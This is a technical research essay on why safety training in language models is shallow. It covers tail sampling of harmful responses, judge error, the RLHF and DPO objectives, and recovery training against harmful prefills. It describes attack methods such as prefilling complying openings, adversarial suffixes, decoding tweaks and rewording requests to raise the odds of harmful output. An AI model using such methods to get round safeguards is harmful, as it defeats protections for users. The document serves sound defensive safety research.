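Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, looked beyond the greedy response without sampling, by calculating probabilities directly from the model's next-token distribution. Starting from the request, they followed at most the two most probable tokens at each step for eight steps, which gives up to 256 openings. Another model labelled each opening harmful or safe, and they added up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

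None of four models gave a harmful greedy response to any of 100 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The probability of a harmful opening was 0.211 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. All four models would score the same on a greedy test, although these probabilities differ by up to a factor of about 100.

The judge saw only eight tokens of each response, so it had to predict how the response would continue, and the model might still have gone on to refuse. The method also ignores every token below the second most probable, so it measures the most likely alternatives to the greedy response and misses most of the tail.

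### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues sampled much further into the tail. For each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreak text, they sampled 10,000 responses from each model at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests with a harmful greedy response and the share with at least one harmful response among the 10,000 samples.

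| Model | Greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge was a small model trained to score responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. One example in their paper that scored 0.75 is a Llama-3.1-8B response that warns that forging identity documents is illegal and then gives general steps "for educational purposes".

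Which of two models is safer can depend on the number of samples. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples, and to more requests beyond that. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have a moderately high probability of responding harmfully to more of the requests, while Llama-3.1-8B has a very low probability on more of them. In a separate test with 100 samples for each of 100 requests, the rates were 11% for Llama-3.1-8B, 17% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% for Phi-4.

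A request is likely to produce a harmful response within n samples if p, the chance that any one response to it is harmful, is above roughly 1/n. By that rule of thumb, p is above 1% for about one request in ten on Llama-3.1-8B and above 0.01% for about three-quarters. For most requests, then, at least 99% of the model's responses are safe, and the 74.0% figure is not the share of its responses that are harmful. If p were the same for every request, that figure would correspond to about one harmful response in 7,400.

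All five models are small by current standards, and Angell and colleagues left out models that reason before answering, so their figures may not carry over to the leading closed models.

### How much of the tail could be judge error

If a judge checks 10,000 responses to each request and wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, it will flag at least one response for about 63% of requests even when every response is safe. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is close to 63%, so judge errors alone could produce a result like this, even at an error rate that would be excellent for most purposes.

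The result for Olmo-3-7B limits this worry. The judge flagged responses to only 17.9% of requests for that model, so even if every flagged response was safe, its error rate on Olmo's responses would be only about one in 50,000. We can use this rate to estimate how much would remain for the other models if the judge made errors equally often on their responses.

| Model | Requests flagged | Requests with real harm, if all of Olmo's flags are errors |
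|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.5% | about 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | about 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | about 56% |
| Phi-4 | 27.1% | about 11% |

On this assumption, most of the result remains for the Llama and Qwen models but less than half of it for Phi-4. The assumption may be wrong because a judge's error rate depends on what it reads. Vague or rambling answers, and answers that discuss a crime without helping anyone commit it, are harder to classify than plain refusals, and Llama-3.1-8B may write more such answers than Olmo does.

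A constant error rate cannot explain all the flags at both 100 and 10,000 samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate would have to be about 0.000135 per response to flag 74.0% of requests after 10,000 samples. That rate would flag only 1.3% of requests after 100 samples, but Angell and colleagues found 11%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation gives 1.0%, but they found 17%. Errors could still be concentrated on certain requests, such as those where a safe answer has to include much of the same information as a harmful one.

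Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes but do not report any human review of the flagged responses. Their main validation compares the 10,000-sample results with an estimate of the same probabilities that needs less computation. Both used the same judge, so their agreement is not evidence that the judge is accurate. Having people read a few hundred flagged responses from each model would resolve much of the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

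Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. For the same experiment with 100 responses per request, they report these shares of requests with at least one success:

| How they judged the responses | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's scoring rules | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

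Some of the responses without a refusal phrase were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The one person who read the responses largely agreed with Qwen3-30B about the requests it flagged, which suggests that a judge with detailed instructions overcounts only modestly. But the reading was subjective and covered only one model, and the judge had 100 chances to make a mistake on each request instead of 10,000.

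Differences in judges may also help explain why studies of the same model disagree. Hajra and colleagues found at least one harmful response from Qwen2.5-7B for 98% to 100% of requests after 1,024 samples, depending on the benchmark. Angell and colleagues found one for 63.9% of requests after almost ten times as many samples. The two teams also used different requests, and only Hajra and colleagues added a random string. Combining such figures into a single estimate of how much harm remains in the tail would be a mistake.

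### Rewording the same request

These figures each apply to one particular wording of each request, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. They estimated p for every version by sampling from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model and correcting for the difference.

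The most harmful rewording of a request often had a p several orders of magnitude higher than the original. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated p rose from about one in a million to 0.19 on Phi-4, from about one in eight million to 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B, and from one in 5,000 to 0.45 on Qwen2.5-7B.

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, so Angell and colleagues checked the effect by sampling responses from the models. The table shows the share of 100 requests that produced at least one harmful response in 100 samples.

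| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

With the most harmful rewording, 100 samples turned up a harmful response about as often as 10,000 samples of the original wording had in the larger test. Angell and colleagues needed about 12,500 samples per request to find that rewording, so the method does not reduce the total sampling needed to find harmful responses. The effect of rewording matters more in ordinary use, where thousands of people may ask for the same thing in their own words and some will happen on a version with a high probability of a harmful response.

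Not every rewording kept the original meaning. In one of the printed pairs, the user first admits wanting to trick a shop into giving a refund, and the rewording leaves this out. A model that helps more readily with the reworded request may be responding reasonably to a less suspicious user. Still, Angell and colleagues consider the rewordings generally equivalent, and such changes are very unlikely to explain the whole rise from 11% to 61%.

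### How large a reduction the tail represents

None of these studies sampled the base versions of the models they tested, so we can't tell how much safety training reduced harmful output. The closest evidence is Qi and colleagues' comparison of the base and aligned Llama-2-7B, but they used truncated sampling, which excludes low-probability tokens, so their results don't show how much training reduced harmful output in the tail.

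Counting the requests that get at least one harmful response can hide a very large improvement. Suppose training lowers p for a request from 0.5 to 0.0001, a 5,000-fold reduction. In 10,000 samples, the base model is almost certain to produce at least one harmful response, and the aligned model still has a 63% chance of doing so. A graph of such counts would show this improvement as a fall from 100% to 63%.

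Hajra and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that safety training suppresses harmful responses without eliminating them. This is true of any model that uses a softmax, however well its developers trained it, because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. It would be more useful to know how much safety training reduced harmful responses to each request. Measuring this would require estimates of p for the base and aligned models under the same settings and with the same judge.

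### Whether the tail matters in deployment

A company that runs a model on its own servers can protect users from much of the model's unlikely harmful output without retraining, by fixing the decoding settings and withdrawing prefilling, as Anthropic has done on several models. OpenRouter, which resells access to models from many companies, tells customers that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. It says the same of Claude Sonnet 5 in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

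The company can also filter the output and watch for accounts that send the same refused request hundreds of times. OpenRouter's guide mentions new real-time safeguards against cyber misuse in Claude Sonnet 5.

Fixing the sampling settings does not necessarily shrink the tail. AWS requires a temperature of 1 for Claude Fable 5, and Angell and colleagues used that temperature for their 10,000 samples. Fixing the temperature at 1 stops users from raising p, but does not lower p below its value at that temperature. Stronger truncation would remove some harmful responses, though Nguyen and colleagues still found some with top-p at 0.9. Removing prefilling does not affect responses that the model samples from the first token.

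A good output filter helps more. The argument for worrying about the tail anyway rests on scale. If all of a billion daily queries were harmful requests, a probability p of one in a million of a harmful response would mean 1,000 such responses a day. Most queries are not harmful requests, so suppose instead that one in a thousand is, which makes a million a day. Suppose also that p is 0.01 for a tenth of these requests and 0.0001 for the rest, roughly the pattern for Llama-3.1-8B.

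| Requests | Number per day | Harmful responses per day | After a filter that blocks 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| p = 0.0001 | 900,000 | 90 | about 1 |

In this example, more than 90% of the harmful responses come from the tenth of requests with the higher p. A company trying to reduce the daily total should start with those requests, and sampling each request a hundred times would be enough to find most of them. Rarer harmful responses matter more if a single one could do severe damage, because even one a day might then be too many. The table also assumes that the filter works equally well on all harmful responses, but it may do worse on unusual ones.

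Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can sample from it as often as they like, without the restrictions a company can enforce on its own servers. But prefilling a few tokens of the response is a much easier way to get a harmful answer, so a determined user has little reason to generate 10,000 responses and search through them. The tail is probably a greater concern for services built on open-weight models, because their users may receive a harmful response without looking for one.

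Fixed settings and filters control which responses reach people, and may well be enough to make the tail a minor problem for a carefully run service, but they don't change the model's own probabilities. If the company later makes a setting adjustable again, releases the weights or lets the model act without a filter, the probability p of a harmful response will again depend on how safety training changed the distribution.

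## Why ordinary training leaves these gaps

A model could have these gaps because training fell short of its goal, or because the goal itself allows them. Better training would address the first problem, but the second requires a different goal. To tell which applies, we can work out whether a perfectly trained model would still have the gaps.

### The distribution that training aims for

Suppose every complete response y has a harm score between 0 and 1. A common way to write the goal of safety training is to choose the distribution P that minimizes

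λ × E[harm(y)] + KL(P || P_base)

The first term is the expected harm of a response sampled from P, and λ sets its weight. The second term keeps the model close to the base model, which helps it stay fluent and capable. This is the RLHF objective with harm as a negative reward and λ = 1/β, so a β of 0.1 corresponds to a λ of 10. The mathematics is the same if the reference is the supervised fine-tuned model instead of the base model.

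Both terms are averages over responses from P, so we can combine them into one:

E[log P(y) − log P_base(y) + λ × harm(y)]

Now define a new distribution, with Z as the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1:

P*(y) = P_base(y) × exp(−λ × harm(y)) / Z

Substituting it turns the objective into KL(P || P*) − log Z. Because Z does not depend on P and the divergence is zero only when P equals P*, P* is the unique optimum. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives the same identity and calls the solution classical.

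The optimum reweights every complete response but gives none a probability of zero. Two equally harmful responses keep their relative odds from the base model, as do two harmless ones. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the exponential factor as a soft constraint, because successful responses stay in roughly the base model's proportions and, in theory, keep their full diversity. The harmful responses that remain keep their diversity in the same way.

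We can also work out how the optimum continues any opening. Let W(s) be the average of exp(−λ × harm) over the base model's completions of an opening s. Then

P*(next token | s) = P_base(next token | s) × W(s + next token) / W(s)

If the opening already determines how harmful the response will be, no later token can change W, so the ratio is 1 and every later token keeps exactly its base-model probability. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derive equivalent results in terms of reward. At the optimum, the logarithm of this ratio is proportional to how much the token changes the value of the response so far.

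Training can therefore change the probability of every complete response and still be shallow by position.

### Two worked cases

Suppose the base model complies with a harmful request 70% of the time and otherwise refuses harmlessly. Let λ be 7, so a fully harmful response (harm score 1) gets a factor of exp(−7), or about 0.0009.

If complying always ends in harm, complying has a weight of 0.7 × 0.0009 at the optimum and refusing has a weight of 0.3, so the probability of complying falls to about 0.2%. Each complying response becomes about 330 times less probable and each refusal about 3.3 times more probable. The probabilities of what follows the opening don't change, so anyone who prefills a complying opening gets the base model's continuation.

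Now suppose 10% of responses that start by complying end safely, perhaps because the model turns back. The optimum divides the odds of a harmful ending by exp(7), or about 1,100, which takes them from 9 to 1 down to about 1 to 122. The share of these responses that end in harm falls from 90% to 0.8%. The model still starts by complying 19% of the time, because doing so now rarely leads to harm.

The table extends the example to other rates of safe endings.

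| Complying openings that end safely in the base model | Probability of complying at the optimum | Harm after complying at the optimum | Overall harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2% | 100% | 0.21% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 90% | 0.21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 48% | 0.21% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.5% | 8.3% | 0.21% |
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 0.8% | 0.16% |

Across the rows, the overall probability of harm hardly varies, while the probability of harm after a complying opening varies more than a hundredfold. The objective can therefore produce a deep change even when only a small share of the base model's complying responses end safely. In the last row, divergence from the base model rises along a harmful response, from about 0.56 at the opening to 2.24 after a complying opening. Qi and colleagues found that it falls in real models.

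### Young's gradient analysis

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that shallow alignment is the optimal result of the standard objective, not a training failure. The analysis tracks h_t, the expected harm of the finished response given its first t tokens, assuming the model writes the rest itself. In the second worked case, h starts at 0.63 in the base model. If the model refuses, h drops to 0. If it complies, h rises to 0.9 and then ends at either 1 or 0.

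The average of h_t over the possible next tokens equals h_{t−1}, which makes the sequence a martingale. The harm of a finished response is its expected value at the start plus the change from each token. These changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of harm. Young calls the variance from position t the harm information at that position. In the example, the opening contributes 0.170 and the continuation 0.063, for a total of 0.233.

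The gradient of expected harm says how each small change to the model's parameters would affect expected harm, and training follows it downhill. Young proves that the contribution of position t to this gradient is

the average, over openings, of Cov(h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | earlier tokens))

The second quantity in the covariance is the direction to move the parameters to make token y_t more likely. If some next tokens lead to more expected harm than others, the covariance shows how to favour the safer ones. The covariance is zero, and the position contributes nothing, if all next tokens lead to the same expected harm.

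Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of tokens that completely determines a response's harm. Beyond the horizon, harm information is zero, and so is each position's contribution to the gradient. Before the horizon, if there is a limit on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its parameters, the size of each position's contribution is at most proportional to the square root of its harm information, so a position with a hundredth of another's harm information has a bound one-tenth as large.

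A further theorem shows that, for small λ, the trained model's divergence from the base model at each position is at most on the order of λ² times the harm information at that position. Young takes this to explain why the divergence curves fall.

### Does the opening settle the harm?

Young concludes in the abstract that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, "regardless of optimization quality". The second worked case is a counterexample, because perfectly optimizing the same objective reduces harm after complying from 90% to 0.8%. The zero-gradient theorem is correct, but the conclusion follows only when the opening determines the harm, a condition Young states in the paper's discussion.

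A short opening almost never meets that condition exactly. Every continuation has some probability, including one that complies for five words and then refuses, so an opening determines harm only if the judge would give every possible continuation the same score. That may be true once a response has given working instructions, because a later apology does not remove them, but it is not true after "Sure, here is". The exact horizon should usually come after the harmful content has appeared, whereas the effects of safety training seem to fade within the first few tokens.

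The weaker version of the argument, in which harm is nearly certain, is more realistic. The table shows how close to certain it would have to be. With λ = 7, most complying openings still end harmfully at the optimum only if fewer than about one in 1,000 of them end safely in the base model. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful response 57% of the time after 40 harmful tokens. If that model were the optimum for λ = 7, the model it started from would have had to continue harmfully about 99.9% of the time after the same openings. This estimate is rough because Qi and colleagues truncated their samples and the real λ is unknown.

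I don't know of a measurement for that starting model, but Kwon found that a short complying prefill made the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B produce harmful content only 64% of the time. That model is much smaller, the prefill was different, and some of the harmless responses may have been poor text. Still, 64% is far below 99.9%, which suggests that training usually stops well short of the optimum.

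A response's training reward may be determined earlier in the text than its actual harm. Training lowers the harm score that a reward model assigns, which can differ from real harm. If the reward model gives the same score to a fully harmful response and one that complies for a sentence and then refuses, the opening determines the reward, and training gives the model no incentive to refuse after a harmful opening. Young lists this among the limitations of the analysis, but it may be the most likely reason for a short horizon in practice. Developers could check for it by using the reward model to score a few hundred responses that begin harmfully and end safely.

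The theorem about divergence also fits the measured curves less closely than it seems to. It holds for small λ, and 7 or 10 is not small. It also averages over openings that the trained model writes itself, which gives little weight to changes in the model's behavior after it has started to comply, whereas Qi and colleagues fed both models harmful answers.

Young also gives a formula for positions before the horizon, which lowers each token's probability according to the expected harm it leads to. This implies that the standard objective changes later tokens wherever it is still undecided whether harm will occur. But expected harm is not quite the right quantity, because it omits the KL penalty for turning back later, which W includes. In the second worked case, W gives the correct compliance rate of 19%, while the base model's expected harm after complying (0.9) would cut it to 0.4% and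 the optimum's (0.008) would leave it at 69%. *Q♯* (2025) similarly notes that methods that steer a model by the reference model's plain expected reward do not in general solve the KL-regularized problem.

A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so training on the opening can also change what comes later. Young accepts this in an appendix but calls such changes irrelevant to safety because, beyond the horizon, they have no correlation with expected harm. Expected harm is constant there by definition, so nothing can correlate with it. This would be true even for a model that had learned to stop after every harmful opening, so it does not support the appendix's further prediction that the aligned model will recover about as often as the base model does.

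### Later tokens that the model already predicts

Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on harm scores. The base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so training on the later words teaches the model little. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The gradient is therefore 0.99 for a first word with probability 0.01, but only 0.01 for a later word with probability 0.99.

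They call this tendency to extend the current text autoregressive consistency. Their formal version assumes that, for any small number ε, there is a position after which the base model gives every next token in the training responses a probability above 1 − ε. Each later token's contribution to the gradient is then at most

C × √(2ε) / (1 − ε)

where C limits how strongly the parameters affect the token scores. They prove a similar bound for DPO, and show that the later probabilities stay close to the base model's over many training steps if the learning rate is small enough.

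The assumption is much stronger than their measurements support. In both base models they tested, the average probability of the next token levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound is 2C, which is larger than the gradient can ever be. At a probability of 0.99, the bound would be a useful 0.14C.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their data support only a soft version of the assumption. They argue that a probability of 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings share the probability of one meaning. That is reasonable for meanings, but fine-tuning trains the model on exact tokens. Consider a 100-token refusal whose first five tokens each have probability 0.01 and whose other 95 each have probability 0.5. The first five add about 23 to the total loss, and the other 95 add about 66. The model would therefore learn quite a lot from the later tokens, though probably more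 about how to word a refusal than about when to refuse.

An average of 0.5 could also come from a mixture of tokens the model is nearly certain about and tokens it is very uncertain about. The argument would then apply only to the nearly certain tokens, and a graph of averages cannot show how many of those there are.

A simpler explanation may account for much of the same behaviour. If the training data contain only complete refusals, the model never sees a response that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This would be a problem even if refusals were hard to predict. Consistent with this explanation, Lyu and colleagues found that a Llama-2-7B-Chat model trained further on plain refusals still failed about three-quarters of the time after a harmful prefill.

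### Gradients that fade with position

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to the structure of autoregressive training. They say the longer context behind later tokens dilutes the gradient as it passes through the attention computations. They also say early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a later token contributes only to its own term.

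The first reason would apply to an older recurrent network, where a signal has to pass through every intermediate word. In a transformer, each position can attend directly to any earlier one, and the loss at every position passes back through the same number of layers. The second reason is partly right, because early internal states do receive gradient from later losses. But all positions share the same parameters, so there is no separate early set that could receive more training.

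Another problem with this explanation is that pretraining uses the same sum of next-token losses. If gradients inevitably faded with position, language models should be poor at predicting later tokens, but Lyu and colleagues found that base models predict them better than the first few. The falling divergence and the base-favored tokens that Bach and colleagues report are consistent with fading gradients, but they fit the other explanations equally well.

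### Harmful responses that training stops seeing

Reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it samples itself. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that this directly suppresses a bad response only if the model samples it. Otherwise, its probability can fall only indirectly, when other responses gain probability or when the model generalizes from similar ones. As training succeeds, bad responses become rarer and receive fewer direct updates, a problem sometimes called sampling starvation.

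For example, a response with probability 0.0001 appears an average of 0.64 times in 6,400 rollouts of the same request and has a 53% chance of never appearing. In 64 rollouts, the average is 0.0064.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a model small enough for an exact calculation. They trained DistilGPT2 on a single prompt with responses of at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and calculated the total probability of responses containing any word from a list of mostly swear words. Two standard reinforcement learning methods reduced this total quickly at first but not much further as training continued. A method designed to find bad responses kept reducing it, with almost the same average reward. Average reward is therefore not a reliable measure of how much probability remains on bad responses. The responses were too short to test depth.

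The second worked case suggests how starvation could produce shallowness. Suppose training changes only the opening and leaves the continuations, 90% of which are harmful, as they were. At best, this reduces compliance to 0.43% and lowers the objective from 4.41 to 1.20. The true optimum is 0.99, so changing the opening alone achieves about 94% of the possible improvement.

| | Base model | Best change to the opening alone | Full optimum |
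|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of complying | 70% | 0.43% | 19% |
| Harm after complying | 90% | 90% | 0.8% |
| Overall harm probability | 63% | 0.38% | 0.16% |
| Objective (lower is better) | 4.41 | 1.20 | 0.99 |

The remaining 6% is also hard to learn. At the start of training, 6,400 rollouts would include about 4,480 that begin by complying, and 448 of those would end safely, giving the model plenty of examples of turning back. Once compliance has fallen to 0.43%, the same number of rollouts would include only about 27 that begin by complying and three that end safely. If the model learns to avoid the opening faster than it learns to turn back, it loses most of the examples that would teach it to turn back.

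On this account, training tends to stall at shallow alignment before it reaches the optimum of its objective. I think this fits the evidence better than the claim that the opening of a response determines whether it is harmful, though nobody seems to have tested this account directly on a large model.

### Preference pairs that leave harm out

DPO has a further problem, because it trains only on the gap between two responses. It shares its ideal solution with RLHF, but a finite set of pairs says nothing directly about responses outside them. Suppose a pair consists of two refusals, one slightly better written than the other, and training changes the probabilities as follows:

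| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Dispreferred refusal | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Harmful answer | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The preferred refusal went from 1.25 to 3 times as likely as the other refusal. With β = 0.1, this change lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.650, even though the harmful answer has become six times as likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that something like this happens in practice. The preferred response can become less likely even as the loss falls, which they call likelihood displacement. They took harmful prompts from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, sampled two responses to each from models that already refused most of the time, and trained the models to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one.

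After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The training was meant to teach only refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

Razin and colleagues trace this displacement to how a model represents words. In a smaller experiment, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". DPO moves the model's internal state towards the representation of "No" and away from that of "Never". Because both words carry a negative meaning, that part of the change largely cancels, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or opposite word. For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal states that correctly ranked groups of training pairs by how much displacement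 they caused.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the damage and raised refusal rates, as did using human-labelled responses from a varied set of models. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop but improved refusals less. DPO can therefore avoid this failure, but a developer who watches only the training loss could miss it.

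A harmful response can also become more likely when it is the dispreferred half of a pair. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace this to what they call gradient entanglement. Write g_w for the gradient of the preferred response's log probability and g_l for that of the dispreferred one. After one small DPO step, with C as a positive constant, the changes are approximately

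preferred: C × (|g_w|² − g_w · g_l)

dispreferred: C × (g_w · g_l − |g_l|²)

The inner product g_w · g_l is large when the same parameter changes would make both responses more likely. If |g_w|² = 4, |g_l|² = 1 and the inner product is 1.5, the log probability of the preferred response rises by 2.5C and that of the dispreferred, harmful response by 0.5C. The gap between them has grown, as DPO requires, but the harmful response has also become more likely. If instead |g_w|² = 1 and |g_l|² = 4, with the same inner product, both responses become less likely.

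When Yuan and colleagues trained models on preferences between summaries, the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries tended to rise together for Mistral 7B and fall together for Llama-3 8B. They found that shared wording is an important cause. When they trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of a message, the preferred label became more likely if each response was a single word. It became less likely if both responses continued with the same words, and the drop was larger when the shared ending was longer. A refusal and a harmful answer usually have little wording in common, so entanglement may be weaker in safety training than in these tests. It would matter more when the two responses give mostly the same information but one leaves out a dangerous detail.

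DPO can also make a model's most likely response even more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that lowering the probability of an already unlikely output moves most of the freed probability to the most likely other output. The effect is stronger the less likely the lowered output was. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) cautions that the preference gap can hide this shift, because the gap can improve while less likely alternatives, including the preferred response, lose probability. At the start of a response, the most likely output is probably a refusal, so this effect would strengthen the greedy response. After a harmful opening, the most likely output could be another harmful continuation, so suppressing one harmful wording might just strengthen another.

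### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes could operate at once, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| The opening settles the harm | Nearly all of the base model's completions of a harmful opening get the same score from the reward model |
| The model already predicts later tokens | Later tokens that surprise the base model change about as much as early ones |
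| Gradients fade with position | The change is concentrated at the start even if the model decides later whether to comply |
| Sampling starvation | Starting rollouts after harmful openings, with the same reward, teaches the model to turn back |
| Preference-gap effects | Refusals lose probability during DPO, and more distinct pairs prevent this |

There is already some evidence against fading gradients. The divergence in *ShallowDefend*'s models peaked near the decision to comply or refuse, as the harm-information account would predict. But *ShallowDefend* also reports that training both changed the decision and made the reply after it safer. The safer reply is harder to explain if nothing after the decision receives a training signal.

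*SAVeR²* reports sustained divergence on safety data, which shows that later positions can change. Divergence on general data stayed very low, so a general shift in style is a less likely cause, though the model could have learned a new style only for safety questions.

Young proposes measuring both the divergence and the probability of recovery at several positions in a harmful response, to test whether such late changes help a model recover. If the aligned model diverges from the base model at late positions but recovers no more often than the base model, the late changes are probably side effects of training on the opening. If it recovers more often, some of the safety training has carried over to later positions.

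That comparison would not distinguish a settled outcome from sampling starvation, since both predict little recovery. A developer could distinguish them by starting half of the rollouts after harmful openings while keeping the reward and the KL term unchanged. If the opening has settled the reward, the model should learn nothing new from these rollouts. If sampling starvation was the problem, the model should start recovering more often. Fine-tuning on written examples of recovery is a less informative test because it changes the training target as well as the openings.

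## Training models to turn back after a harmful opening

Ordinary safety training includes few responses that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so most attempts to change object (c), what a model writes after a harmful opening, start by constructing such responses.

### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues built each example from a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal that breaks in abruptly. Meta has not published the training pipeline for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so they fine-tuned the finished model on 256 of these examples instead of retraining it. The loss is

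0.2 × average[−log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × average[−log P(usual answer | ordinary request)]

The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model learns to refuse after them but not to write them. The length of the harmful opening, k, is 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and is otherwise equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. One pass through the data therefore contains about 128 harmful openings, with one or two of each length. The second term uses the original model's answers to everyday instructions to discourage other changes in behaviour.

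| Test | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| 5-token prefill | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40-token prefill | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The suffix test adds text to the prompt that an automated search has chosen to make a complying opening more likely.

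Half of the training examples are ordinary refusals, so extra practice at refusing could explain some of the improvement. Lyu and colleagues controlled for this in the prefill result by training two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data, one on plain refusals and the other on refusals that follow 50 harmful tokens. After a 25-token prefill, the first copy gave harmful responses 75.3% of the time and the second 3.8%, so the harmful openings account for nearly all of the improvement.

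The decoding result is harder to attribute because the model may be less likely to start complying, more likely to recover once it has started, or both. Either way, training aimed at object (c) also seems to have lowered the harm probability, object (b).

Recovery training gives little protection against further training. Qi and colleagues found that a model trained this way stayed slightly safer than the original after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

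### A recovery penalty

Young proposes a related objective and works out its optimum. It adds a penalty to the standard objective for every position in a harmful opening at which the model fails to turn back:

μ × average over harmful openings of Σ γ^(t−1) × (1 − P(recovery token at position t))

A recovery token is one from a fixed list, such as "Sorry". The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty, and a γ below 1 makes later positions count for less. Where the text so far has already settled how harmful the response is, the optimum has a simple form:

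log-odds of recovery = log-odds in the base model + μγ^(t−1)

Suppose the base model would write a recovery token with probability 0.001 at any position, and μ is 10. With γ = 1, the penalty multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the probability of recovery rises to 96% at every position. With γ = 0.99, the probability is 80% at the 20th token, 31% at the 50th and 3.9% at the 100th. If the probability then stayed at 3.9% per token, the model would still interrupt the harmful text after about 25 more tokens on average.

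The penalty can only amplify a tendency that the base model already has. Each tenfold drop in the base model's probability of recovery requires about 2.3 more units of penalty to reach the same result. The penalty also depends on which tokens the model produces, not on whether it refuses. Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", which can begin "I cannot help" but also a sentence that continues the harmful answer.

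The optimum may move further than the formula implies. In Young's objective, the KL term averages over responses written by the trained model, while the penalty averages over a chosen set of harmful openings. The derivation gives the two equal weight at each opening. If the model almost never writes an opening in that set, the KL term should have much less weight there, and the odds should shift further. For the same reason, recovery should add little to the model's overall divergence from the base model. Young expects deeper alignment to reduce fluency or knowledge somewhat, but the small added divergence suggests that the loss in ordinary use could be small.

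The penalty applies only to the openings in the chosen set. Qi and colleagues' training data correspond roughly to a set of openings up to 100 tokens long, so it is unclear what happens after longer ones.

### How refusal changes with depth

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tests much longer prefills. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They gave the first part of each answer to other models and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases.

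| Model | Length of prefill | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary aligned models, including gpt-oss | 25 tokens | below 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 tokens | below 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B with recovery training | 100 tokens | about 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B with recovery training | 500 tokens | 47% to 61% |
| Gemma-2-9B without it | 500 tokens | 0% to 1.3% |

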